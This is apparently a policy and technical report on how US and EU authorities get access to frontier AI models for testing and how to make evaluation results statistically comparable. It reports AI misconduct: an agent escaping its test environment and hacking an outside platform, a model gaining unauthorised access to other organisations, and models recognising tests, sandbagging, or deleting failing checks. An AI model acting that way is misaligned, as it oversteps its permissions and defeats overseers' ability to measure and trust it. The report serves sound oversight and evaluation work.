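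Developers want to keep unreleased products secret from competitors, and the government wants to keep its test questions secret. But the terms of their testing agreements are confidential too. NIST's announcement doesn't say how long testers get, whether a developer can limit the scope of a test, or who decides what to publish. This is normal for the field. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluations usually take place under custom contracts that neither regulators nor the public can see.

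By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. This is good evidence that companies cooperate and that testers see models early, but weaker evidence about the quality of the testing. NIST doesn't break the figure down by company or type of test, and its wording suggests the figure includes assessments after release. Readers also can't tell from it whether any result changed a developer's plans.

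Executive Order 14409 has since called for a further voluntary framework for access to models up to 30 days before their release. The White House finalised the framework in August and had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### The EU's legal powers

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for those whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

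The European Commission acts through its AI Office, which normally begins by asking the provider for documents. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the office may evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal testing and safeguards before it requests access. The request must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for failing to comply.

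*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out what access to a model the European Commission can request. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system while it runs. It can also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can set minimum speeds, so that a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow for testing. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the testers do, which would remove much of the risk of leaking test questions through an API.

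The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. Providers can object to an expert but can't choose one. Because the field is small and companies are the main customers for testing, the rule on contracts could count against many of the people who know the models best.

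A provider that breaks the rules or refuses access faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage.

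So far the Commission has used the lightest of these powers, the request for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the requests went to dozens of companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

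That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent the companies requests on matters including external evaluation, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, perhaps partly because it mainly governs models on the EU market and the OpenAI incident began in a test.

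In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes this threat as new in connection with specific incidents. By late November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail, including about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the Commission to move on to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. The signatories also want the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, since the most demanding duties currently rely on the companies' own declarations.

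### External evaluators under the code of practice

Providers can sign the Act's code of practice to demonstrate compliance, though they may also comply in other ways. Under the code, signatories should involve qualified, independent external evaluators for systemic-risk models and give them "appropriate" access, information and time. These evaluators work with the provider as part of its own risk assessment and are separate from the experts whom the Commission may appoint under Article 92.

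The code is fairly specific about testing time but vague about access. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, about four times what the outside testers of the two Claude models got. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, when the Act's duties already applied but the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. On access, the code says "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues suggest that these correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, with the developer sharing more information at each step. If the AI Office adopted that reading, a provider releasing a much more capable model would have to offer more than prompts and outputs. This is only the researchers' proposal, however, and a provider could argue that the code requires less.

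The AI Office is also working out which evaluators count as qualified and independent. In July 2026 it presented a draft scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that evaluators should have relevant expertise and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants asked for clearer criteria, particularly on financial independence. Those criteria will be hard to settle while providers pay for many of these evaluations and control access to the models.

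### How the two routes compare

The voluntary route is much faster. The US centre has tested models before their release, while the EU's first requests for information were still leading to follow-up questions three months later. Some of this delay comes from the law, which requires the AI Office to explain its requests, consult the Board, and show that documents weren't enough if it wants to test for compliance. Those safeguards are reasonable when a fine may follow, but a new model can be out of date before the process ends.

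On paper, the EU has the stronger claim to deep access. Nothing public suggests that the US centre's agreements give it anything like employee-level access. But the centre has tested models with their safeguards removed, while the Commission had announced no Article 92 evaluation by early December. A right to inspect a model's weights is also of little use without staff with the expertise to use it. The EU unit responsible had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

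The routes differ most when a developer refuses. NIST has announced no penalty for a company that declines to sign or holds back a model. The US centre can then test only what is publicly available, as it has done with Chinese models, though the federal government can still put pressure on the company in other ways, such as through procurement or export controls. In the EU, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses, and can restrict or withdraw its model. The developer could respond by keeping the model out of Europe. Europeans would then go without the product, and the Commission would have little basis for demanding access.

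### The case for and against voluntary access

Supporters of voluntary access can point to the 40 evaluations. Companies hand over unreleased models partly because they get useful feedback and don't expect the testers to punish them for the findings. A company that answers a regulator has to assume that anything it supplies could support a fine, so its lawyers are likely to keep the answers narrow. Agreements can also change faster than laws, and NIST says that it drafted its agreements to allow a rapid response to new developments. Nextgov/FCW quotes the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, praising the centre for bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis". A trade group would be expected to favour voluntary terms, but the companies' willingness to take part is some evidence that the arrangement works for them.

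The main objection is that the company under test helps to set the terms. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access, so a tester who publishes an embarrassing result may get less access to the next model. A government institute with no legal powers is in a similar position. The US centre also has few resources to bargain with. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, and it had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). When findings aren't published, a developer that ignores a warning has less reason to fear public criticism.

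Companies' own safety policies give some idea of the terms developers choose when they write them alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and the best was 34%. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, and some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. The criteria are demanding, and a policy document isn't the same as an agreement negotiated with a government. Still, the study suggests that developers will keep as much discretion as they can, and governments should expect this when they negotiate access.

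Voluntary access has produced far more testing than compulsory access so far, and governments should keep it. But it works worst with the developers that most need testing, since a company with something to hide can decline. A legal power to compel access would help even if governments rarely used it, because a company that refused a voluntary test could then face a compulsory one. The EU's power will have that effect only if companies believe that the Commission can carry out an evaluation, and completing one would be the most direct way to convince them.

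## How to make results from different testers comparable

Two agencies can have equal access to a model, do careful work, and still report different scores for it. They may have chosen different questions, or the model's answers may have varied from run to run. One agency may have put more effort into elicitation. They may have tested different versions of the model without knowing it, or marked similar answers differently. Testers can estimate how much of the gap is due to chance. Adding more questions doesn't shrink the rest, so they have to agree on a method or at least record what they did.

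### How much of a score is chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that testers could have asked. Testers want the model's average over the whole pool, and a different draw would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For questions marked right or wrong, it is

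SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a score of 67% on 600 questions, like the best result on DualChem, this gives

SE = √(0.67 × 0.33 / 600) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, which here is about 3.8 points. Halving the interval would take four times as many questions.

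The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but in many tests they aren't. A reading test may ask several questions about one passage, and a multilingual test may put the same question in ten languages. Miller measured the effect on real models, using a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, so an agency that ignored the grouping would report a standard error about a third of the correct size.

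Models also answer the same question differently on different attempts. Asking each question several times reduces this source of error, but not the error from the choice of questions. In Miller's worked example, where difficulty is spread evenly across the questions, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the total variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking it four times cuts the variance by half. The most that repeated attempts can cut the variance in this example is two-thirds.

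Some testers try to remove the variation by setting the model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. Miller advises against this because it changes the model's behaviour and can make scores less precise. Answers also still vary at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider groups requests on its servers, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

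Two agencies can reach opposite conclusions from the same data without either making a mistake. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarises a February 2026 report that distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" (a model's performance on the exact questions in the test) from "generalized accuracy" (its performance on the wider pool of similar questions). The standard error above is for generalized accuracy. It is too large for benchmark accuracy, where the questions are fixed and only the variation between attempts matters. One model can therefore be clearly better than another on the benchmark but not clearly better on the wider pool. Most readers of a government result care about the wider pool, so generalized accuracy is the better default, but the agency should say which one it means.

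### Comparing two models

Suppose one agency tests model A on 600 questions, another tests model B on a separate 600 from the same pool, and both scores are near 67%. The standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²) ≈ √(1.9² + 1.9²) ≈ 2.7 points

so the scores must differ by about 1.96 × 2.7, or 5.3 points, before the agencies can tell the models apart at the usual 95% level. Many readers check instead whether the two confidence intervals overlap. That test is too strict, because these intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are about 7.5 points apart.

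Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison sharper. If a question is hard for both, it lowers both scores and has no effect on the difference. Miller's formula for this paired comparison is

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across the questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the gap needed falls from 5.3 points to 3.8.

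For example, suppose A gets 402 of the 600 questions right (67%) and B gets 378 (63%). If the models had answered different sets of questions, a gap of four points could easily be chance. Because they answered the same ones, the analyst can look at where they disagree. If only A was right on 62 questions and only B on 38, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points. The 95% interval for A's lead then runs from roughly 0.7 to 7.3 points, so A is probably better, though perhaps not by much.

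Paired comparison requires the result for each question, but testers often publish only averages. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on a common scale, uses average scores because question-level results were missing for many of those benchmarks. Agencies with secret tests could still share a list of question numbers marked right or wrong, which would reveal very little about the questions.

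When the UK institute and the US centre jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, they reported 95% confidence intervals for its scores on developing software exploits, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Not all testers report such intervals, and the omission matters. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for calculating them, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

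Comparing a model with itself is an easy safeguard. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by running its whole procedure on two samples from the same model. Two agencies could do the same by both testing one unchanged open-weight model before they compare anything else. If their scores differ by more than chance would explain, the cause must be their methods or how they run the model.

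### Separating hard questions from weak models

Agencies often can't use the same questions, particularly when the questions are classified, so they need a way to tell whether a low score comes from a hard test or a weak AI model. The simplest is the Rasch model, a version of the item response theory that Ellison and colleagues used on biology benchmarks. It keeps that theory's parameters for ability (θ) and difficulty (b), but treats every question as equally good at separating strong AI models from weak ones (a = 1). An AI model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. Two agencies using questions of these different difficulties could therefore correctly report 73% and 27% for the same AI model.

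To put their tests on one scale, two agencies need some overlap, either a few shared questions or a few AI models that both have tested. Without it, nobody can tell whether one agency's lower scores come from harder questions or weaker models. Open-weight models work well as the shared models because both agencies can keep an identical copy.

Expert opinion is a poor guide to how hard questions are for AI models. In the report that NIST summarises, researchers fitted a related statistical model to the results of 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models. Agencies that each asked experts for "graduate-level" questions could easily end up with tests of different difficulty.

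The same methods can find faulty questions. Under the Rasch model, AI models that get one question right should also tend to get the others right. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) flags questions that break this pattern as probably invalid. If the strongest models keep missing a question that weak ones get right, the answer key may be wrong. This check is especially useful for held-out tests, whose questions outsiders can't inspect.

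Difficulty models rest on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that a more able AI model has a better chance on every question, which is false for a model that is good at chemistry but poor at physics. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out this assumption and proposes a more flexible alternative. The second is that, once ability is accounted for, success on one question does not help predict success on the next. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends the method but says that this assumption can be doubtful for AI benchmarks.

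Item response theory is worth its added complexity mainly when testers have used different questions. When every AI model has answered the same questions, it changes the rankings little. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that the method's ability estimates ranked models almost exactly as raw safety scores did, with rank correlations of 0.97 or higher. The estimates did separate 19 models that had all scored between 95% and 100% on one benchmark, but those models failed so few questions that some of the finer ranking may be noise.

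### Elicitation and the version tested

The international network recommends marking every model's answers by the same criteria, but it is more flexible about how testers obtain the answers. Using one standard prompt treats all models alike, but a model that the prompt doesn't suit may look weaker than it is. If testers instead look for the best prompt for each model, the score also depends on the testers' skill. Tailoring the prompt is better for national security tests, because an attacker won't stick to a standard one. An agency that reports both a standard run and a best-effort run lets others see how much the extra effort raised the score.

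Testers who tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score will overstate the model's ability. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using a handful of questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning the prompts, and 20–30% for the final score. Scoring on fewer questions makes the result less precise. If a tester keeps a quarter of a 600-question test for the final score, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 67% widens from 3.8 points either side to 7.5. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a tester with a large set of questions can tune on a much smaller share.

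The number of attempts can matter even more. Some testers count a task as solved if any one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. One agency might therefore report 30% and another 83% for the same model on the same task. Both figures would be correct, but the 83% is relevant to an attacker who can retry freely, and the 30% to a hospital that needs a correct answer the first time.

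Agencies may test different versions of a model under the same name. Companies that host a model may shorten the amount of text it can take in, or store its parameters less precisely to save money, and these changes can make it less capable, as can software bugs. The network suggests a small trial run to check whether the scores roughly match those the developer or others have published. This catches broken set-ups, but testers should investigate a mismatch before changing anything, because sometimes the published score is wrong.

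Models can also exploit gaps in the test environment. They may look up the answers online, delete a check they are failing, or find a solution file someone left behind. If one agency allows internet access and the other doesn't, the first may be measuring how well the model searches for the answers.

### Correcting for a faulty automated judge

Suppose testers want to know how often a model gives harmful answers and use another model to mark them. The judge's sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. If the true harmful rate is p, the judge will on average report

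observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

If 10% of a model's answers are harmful, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 correctly flags 80% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, so it reports a harmful rate of 12.5% (0.08 + 0.045). A judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90 reports 15% (0.06 + 0.09), and 60% of the answers it flags are harmless. Whether a judge overstates or understates the harmful rate depends on the true rate.

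| True harmful rate | Reported by the judge at 0.80 and 0.95 | Reported by the judge at 0.60 and 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 15% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 35% | 30% |

A poor judge also understates improvement. If a developer halves the true rate of harmful responses from 10% to 5%, the rate measured with the weaker judge falls by only a sixth, from 15% to 12.5%.

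Testers who know the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the weaker judge, this gives (0.15 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.90 − 1), which is again 10%. In practice, testers have to estimate the error rates by having people mark a sample of the same answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to include the uncertainty from that sample in the final interval. In one of its examples, an interval narrower than ten percentage points required about 200 human labels, even with unlimited machine-marked answers.

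The rates of rare harms are harder to estimate precisely. Suppose the judge marks 1,000 answers and people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers. If the corrected rate is 10%, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of error of about six points for the better judge and about 12 for the weaker one, whose result therefore doesn't rule out zero. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating specificity, so testers should put more of their labelling effort into harmless answers. Lee and colleagues propose starting with about ten labels of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

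The correction can still mislead when testers compare two models, because a judge may be better at marking one model's answers than the other's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a judge that guesses. On a set of biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from a Qwen model but 0.09 on answers from a Gemma model. Fiedler found a case in which applying one model's correction to both confidently identified the wrong model as better. Agencies therefore need human labels for each model they compare, so automated judging saves much less work. Joint tests between countries need the same check for each language.

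The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions add further error, which testers rarely count. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53–70% too small in tests of safety and ideology, so correct intervals would have been two to three times as wide. Adding questions makes this worse, because it narrows the reported interval without correcting the score. Having several judges score a subset of the answers, using several versions of the instructions, gives a better estimate of the real uncertainty.

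### Designing an uplift study

An uplift study measures a difference between groups of people, so the testers also have to control who takes part and what help they get. Random assignment keeps the more skilled participants from ending up mostly in one group. The control group should have whatever people would use without the model, usually the ordinary internet. This has become harder to arrange as search engines have added AI answers, and two studies that treat those answers differently will measure different things. Participants will know whether they have an AI model, but testers can keep this from the people who mark their work.

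The sample size depends on how common success is. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 95% level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 people per group. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 77 and 76, with completion rates of about 5% and 7%, so it had little chance of detecting even a doubling. A rise from 50% to 70% takes only about 90 people per group. This is a good reason to measure intermediate steps, which more people complete, but success at one step is weaker evidence that someone could cause harm. Testers should choose the main outcome before they see any results, or they may be tempted to report whichever step showed the effect they expected.

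Randomized controlled trials of AI are hard to compare partly because each team builds its own tasks. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials and identified standard task libraries and version-controlled test infrastructure as emerging solutions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines, drawing on medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering.

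An uplift result also depends on which models people used. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed participants' transcripts from the 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so participants' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method, while a 2026 model got both right. Novices might still fail with better advice, but the improvement means that agencies shouldn't treat the 2025 result as evidence that current models are safe.

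The US centre's draft guide on uplift (NIST SP 2400-801) is still open for comment, so for now agencies have to agree on their designs case by case.

### When models recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Apollo Research feared that this was untrue of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The international network now warns evaluators that a model's behaviour may change when something in the input suggests a test. When the model's written reasoning mentions the test, the network asks evaluators to report this with the score. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet have an established way to measure how often that happens.

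Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of certain requests in real use. If it recognises 60% of the test requests as tests and gives no harmful answers to those, testers will measure a rate of 4%. A larger sample would only make them more confident in the wrong number. A second agency with more artificial questions might measure 1%, because the model recognises more of them as tests, and wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

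A model that recognises a test could also deliberately underperform, which would lower its capability score, although the UK institute had seen no evidence up to late 2025 of models attempting this spontaneously. In both cases the model looks safer than it is. A good result on a test that the model could recognise is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in use, but a bad result still shows that it can behave badly.

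Testers can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by writing pairs of requests that differ only in how much they resemble a test, and comparing the model's behaviour. They can also use another AI model to search transcripts for signs that the tested model recognised the test, but this automated judge can make mistakes. With a specificity of 0.95, it would flag 5% of transcripts that contain no such sign, so people need to check a sample of its findings.

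### The record to share with a result

NIST's draft guide on benchmark practice, AI 800-2, covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST based it partly on the US centre's experience of testing frontier models with American developers. The international network's guide builds on it and lists what evaluators should keep. Most of the record below comes from that list. The additions are question-level results, the judge's error rates for each model, and the details of uplift studies, which the network's guide doesn't cover.

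| Part of the record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What the test measures, and whether the score refers to these questions or the wider pool |
| Questions | Version of the test, number of questions, any grouping, and which ones the testers used for tuning |
| Model | Exact version, host, dates of testing, known serving details, and whether safeguards were on |
| Elicitation | Prompts, temperature, reasoning effort, tools, computing budget, number of attempts, and the settings that testers tried and rejected |
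| Software | Exact version of the code, sandbox settings, and internet access |
| Scoring | Marking criteria, the judge's version and instructions, and its sensitivity and specificity for each model, with the size of the human-labelled sample |
| Results | The outcome of every attempt at every question, how the testers combined them, and the standard error with its method |
| Problems | Refusals, cheating, signs that the model recognised the test, and any runs that testers excluded |
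| Uplift studies | Who took part, how the testers assigned them, what the control group could use, the main outcome and when the testers chose it, and how many people dropped out |

The full logs of the model and the judge should accompany this record wherever security allows. Tests of agents need particular attention to repeated attempts, because an average success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent completes the same task every time. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers urged NIST to consider their work on agent reliability.

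Even a complete record of a test isn't enough to repeat it if the questions are secret. A second agency needs staff who are allowed to see the questions, or it has to ask the first agency to rerun the test. A rerun can show whether the score was a fluke, but it will repeat any mistake in the questions or the answer key.

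## How agencies within the US government share testing work

An agency that wants to reuse another agency's test needs a good record of it and may also need the questions, access to the same model, or advice from the people who designed the test. US agencies share testing work through two largely separate arrangements. TRAINS covers national security testing of frontier models. For everyday government use of AI, the General Services Administration (GSA) offers shared tools, and the White House budget office sets the rules on testing.

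### What agencies can share

| What they share | What it saves | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| People | Recruiting scarce specialists | The lending agency goes short, and security clearances take time |
| Methods | Designing a test from scratch | Agencies test for different purposes |
| Tools and test data | Writing questions and software | Secrecy, privacy and the risk of leaks |
| Model access | Negotiating separately with each developer | Agreements that limit who may use the model |
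| Results | Running the test at all | Classification, confidentiality, and differences in how agencies use the model |

Specialists bring knowledge that is hard to put in a manual, such as which step of making a chemical weapon amateurs usually fail at. The 2025 AI Action Plan (AGORA's copy) recommends a talent exchange that would quickly lend data scientists and software engineers to agencies that need them. Lending doesn't increase the government's total number of experts, so it suits short jobs better than permanent gaps.

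Testing methods contain few secrets and are the easiest thing for agencies to share, but sharing them saves the least work, because two agencies that follow the same guide still have to write their own test questions.

Sharing the questions and software can save much more. Suppose ten agencies need a test that takes one team six months to write. Writing it separately would take 60 team-months. If one agency wrote the test and the other nine each took a month to adapt it, the total would be 15. But if each adaptation took five months because every agency has its own rules and records, the total would be 51, and the savings would hardly justify the time spent coordinating.

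Sharing also makes it harder to keep test questions secret. If each agency holding a set of questions has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one of ten agencies leaks it is about 18% (1 − 0.98^10). Agencies can avoid this added risk if one of them keeps the questions and runs the others' models on them, which is how NIST's AITE platform works.

When agencies share access to a model, the developer doesn't have to negotiate with each one separately, and the agencies don't each need their own lawyers to arrange it. Shared results save the most work, because the second agency doesn't have to test at all. They are also the easiest to misuse, since a model that summarises contracts well for one agency may do badly on another's medical records.

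### How TRAINS works

The US centre launched the TRAINS task force on 20 November 2024 as part of a whole-of-government approach that a presidential national security memorandum had called for. By May 2026, the task force had participants from more than ten agencies. It's hard to tell how much it has grown, because NIST doesn't name the new agencies or explain whether it counts a body such as the National Security Agency (NSA) separately from its parent department.

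Testing starts with the US centre because it has the agreements with developers. According to NIST, evaluators from other agencies may then take part in the test and give feedback through TRAINS. Members can also contribute before there is a specific model to test. They agreed at the outset to develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks together, to do joint risk assessments and red teaming, and to lend the task force expertise, technical infrastructure and other resources.

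Suppose a new model gives a detailed answer about dispersing radioactive material. To judge the danger well, the centre's staff and a weapons scientist from a national laboratory would need to work together. The staff can work out how reliably the model produces that answer and how much elicitation it took, and the scientist can tell whether the answer gets past the step where most attempts would fail.

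NIST lists the subjects TRAINS covers, including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. It doesn't say publicly which member handles which subject, so the table is partly based on each member's usual work.

| Founding member | What it can contribute |
|---|---|
| US centre | The chair, the agreements with developers, and unclassified evaluations |
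| Department of Energy and ten national laboratories | Nuclear and radiological expertise, classified research, and supercomputers |
| Department of Defense, including its Chief Digital and AI Office and the NSA | Knowledge of military uses and cyber operations |
| Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA | Knowledge of how to defend critical infrastructure |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH), part of the Department of Health and Human Services | Expertise in biology and medicine |

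The most important division has been between unclassified and classified work. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing, lists the tasks that the commerce secretary gave the centre in 2025, including unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and coordination with other agencies on methods and tests. The Department of Energy already funds classified AI research. It also runs three of the world's fastest supercomputers, Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, which could host models far too large for ordinary office computers. Its laboratories have their own partnerships with leading AI companies, so government scientists can work with those companies without going through the centre.

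NIST's list of the ten Energy laboratories in TRAINS includes the three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) and also Lawrence Berkeley, which does open science. At least one of the ten saw TRAINS as a job for people who understand AI and its users, not only for weapons experts. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist who leads its work on AI literacy, and Nathan Hodas, who leads its investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Baweja expected to help evaluate models before deployment and judge whether people could use them for harm. Hodas hoped that exploring the models' strengths and weaknesses would show which safeguards they need.

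Much more information is public about who belongs to TRAINS than about what it has done. NIST doesn't report how many of the centre's 40 or so evaluations other agencies joined, who sees the raw results, or what happens when two agencies disagree about them.

### Shared tools for everyday use: USAi and the GSA partnership

GSA launched USAi in August 2025 so that federal staff could try commercial models on everyday tasks, such as summarising a case file, before their agencies bought anything.

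GSA decides which models appear on USAi, a role an official described to FedScoop as "curator of sorts". A month after the launch, the platform offered models from OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Staff can compare two models, while GSA collects data on how the models and their users behave and gives agencies scores, FedScoop reported. An agency can then buy a model it likes through the ordinary federal marketplace. The platform saves each agency from setting up its own secure trial with each company. Scores based on ordinary use can mislead, however, because staff may give their hardest work to the model they trust most. Giving both models the same tasks avoids that problem.

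Zach Whitman, GSA's AI chief, told FedScoop that agencies don't fully control a shared platform or choose all its models, and that a tool only one agency needs is unlikely to become GSA's priority. USAi is also still fairly small. GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* quotes GSA budget documents that list 15 pilot agencies, with many more on a waiting list. GSA planned to start charging agencies in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. The fees could pay for expansion, but they could also deter small agencies, which are the least able to run their own tests.

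In March 2026 GSA and the US centre signed a memorandum to support the platform with better measurement. The centre provides tools and advice on methods, and helps GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and test models within real federal workflows. GSA says one aim is to avoid duplicated effort. The two also plan to produce guidelines and checklists that other agencies can use for their own missions. ExecutiveGov adds that the centre will help with guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring them afterwards.

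This division of work is sensible, because the centre knows how to measure models and GSA has the users and the purchasing power. But the announcement left out most of what an agency would need to judge the results. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that a GSA spokesman didn't answer a reporter's questions about how GSA currently evaluates models, what the scoring rubric would look like and whether GSA would publish the assessments.

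GSA has also worked on a standard contract clause for AI. The draft it published around the time of the partnership gave the government the right to test a vendor's system for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things. Including this right in a standard contract would give every buyer some model access without a separate negotiation. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA issued the clause around the start of October 2026. Some people who had commented on earlier versions were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice.

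### The budget office's rules on testing before use

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for most federal uses of AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, requires testing before an agency puts AI to a "high-impact" use. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that uses in 15 categories are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, eligibility for benefits, and risk assessments of criminal suspects. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing.

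The test has to reflect the results the agency expects in the real world. Agencies often can't access a vendor's model, code or data, and OMB then requires them to test in another way. They can query the service and observe its answers, or give the vendor the test data and get the results back. The second method lets the vendor see the test, and OMB elsewhere encourages agencies to check that vendors haven't trained on test data. An agency that uses this method should not reuse those questions, and should keep others that the vendor hasn't seen for later tests.

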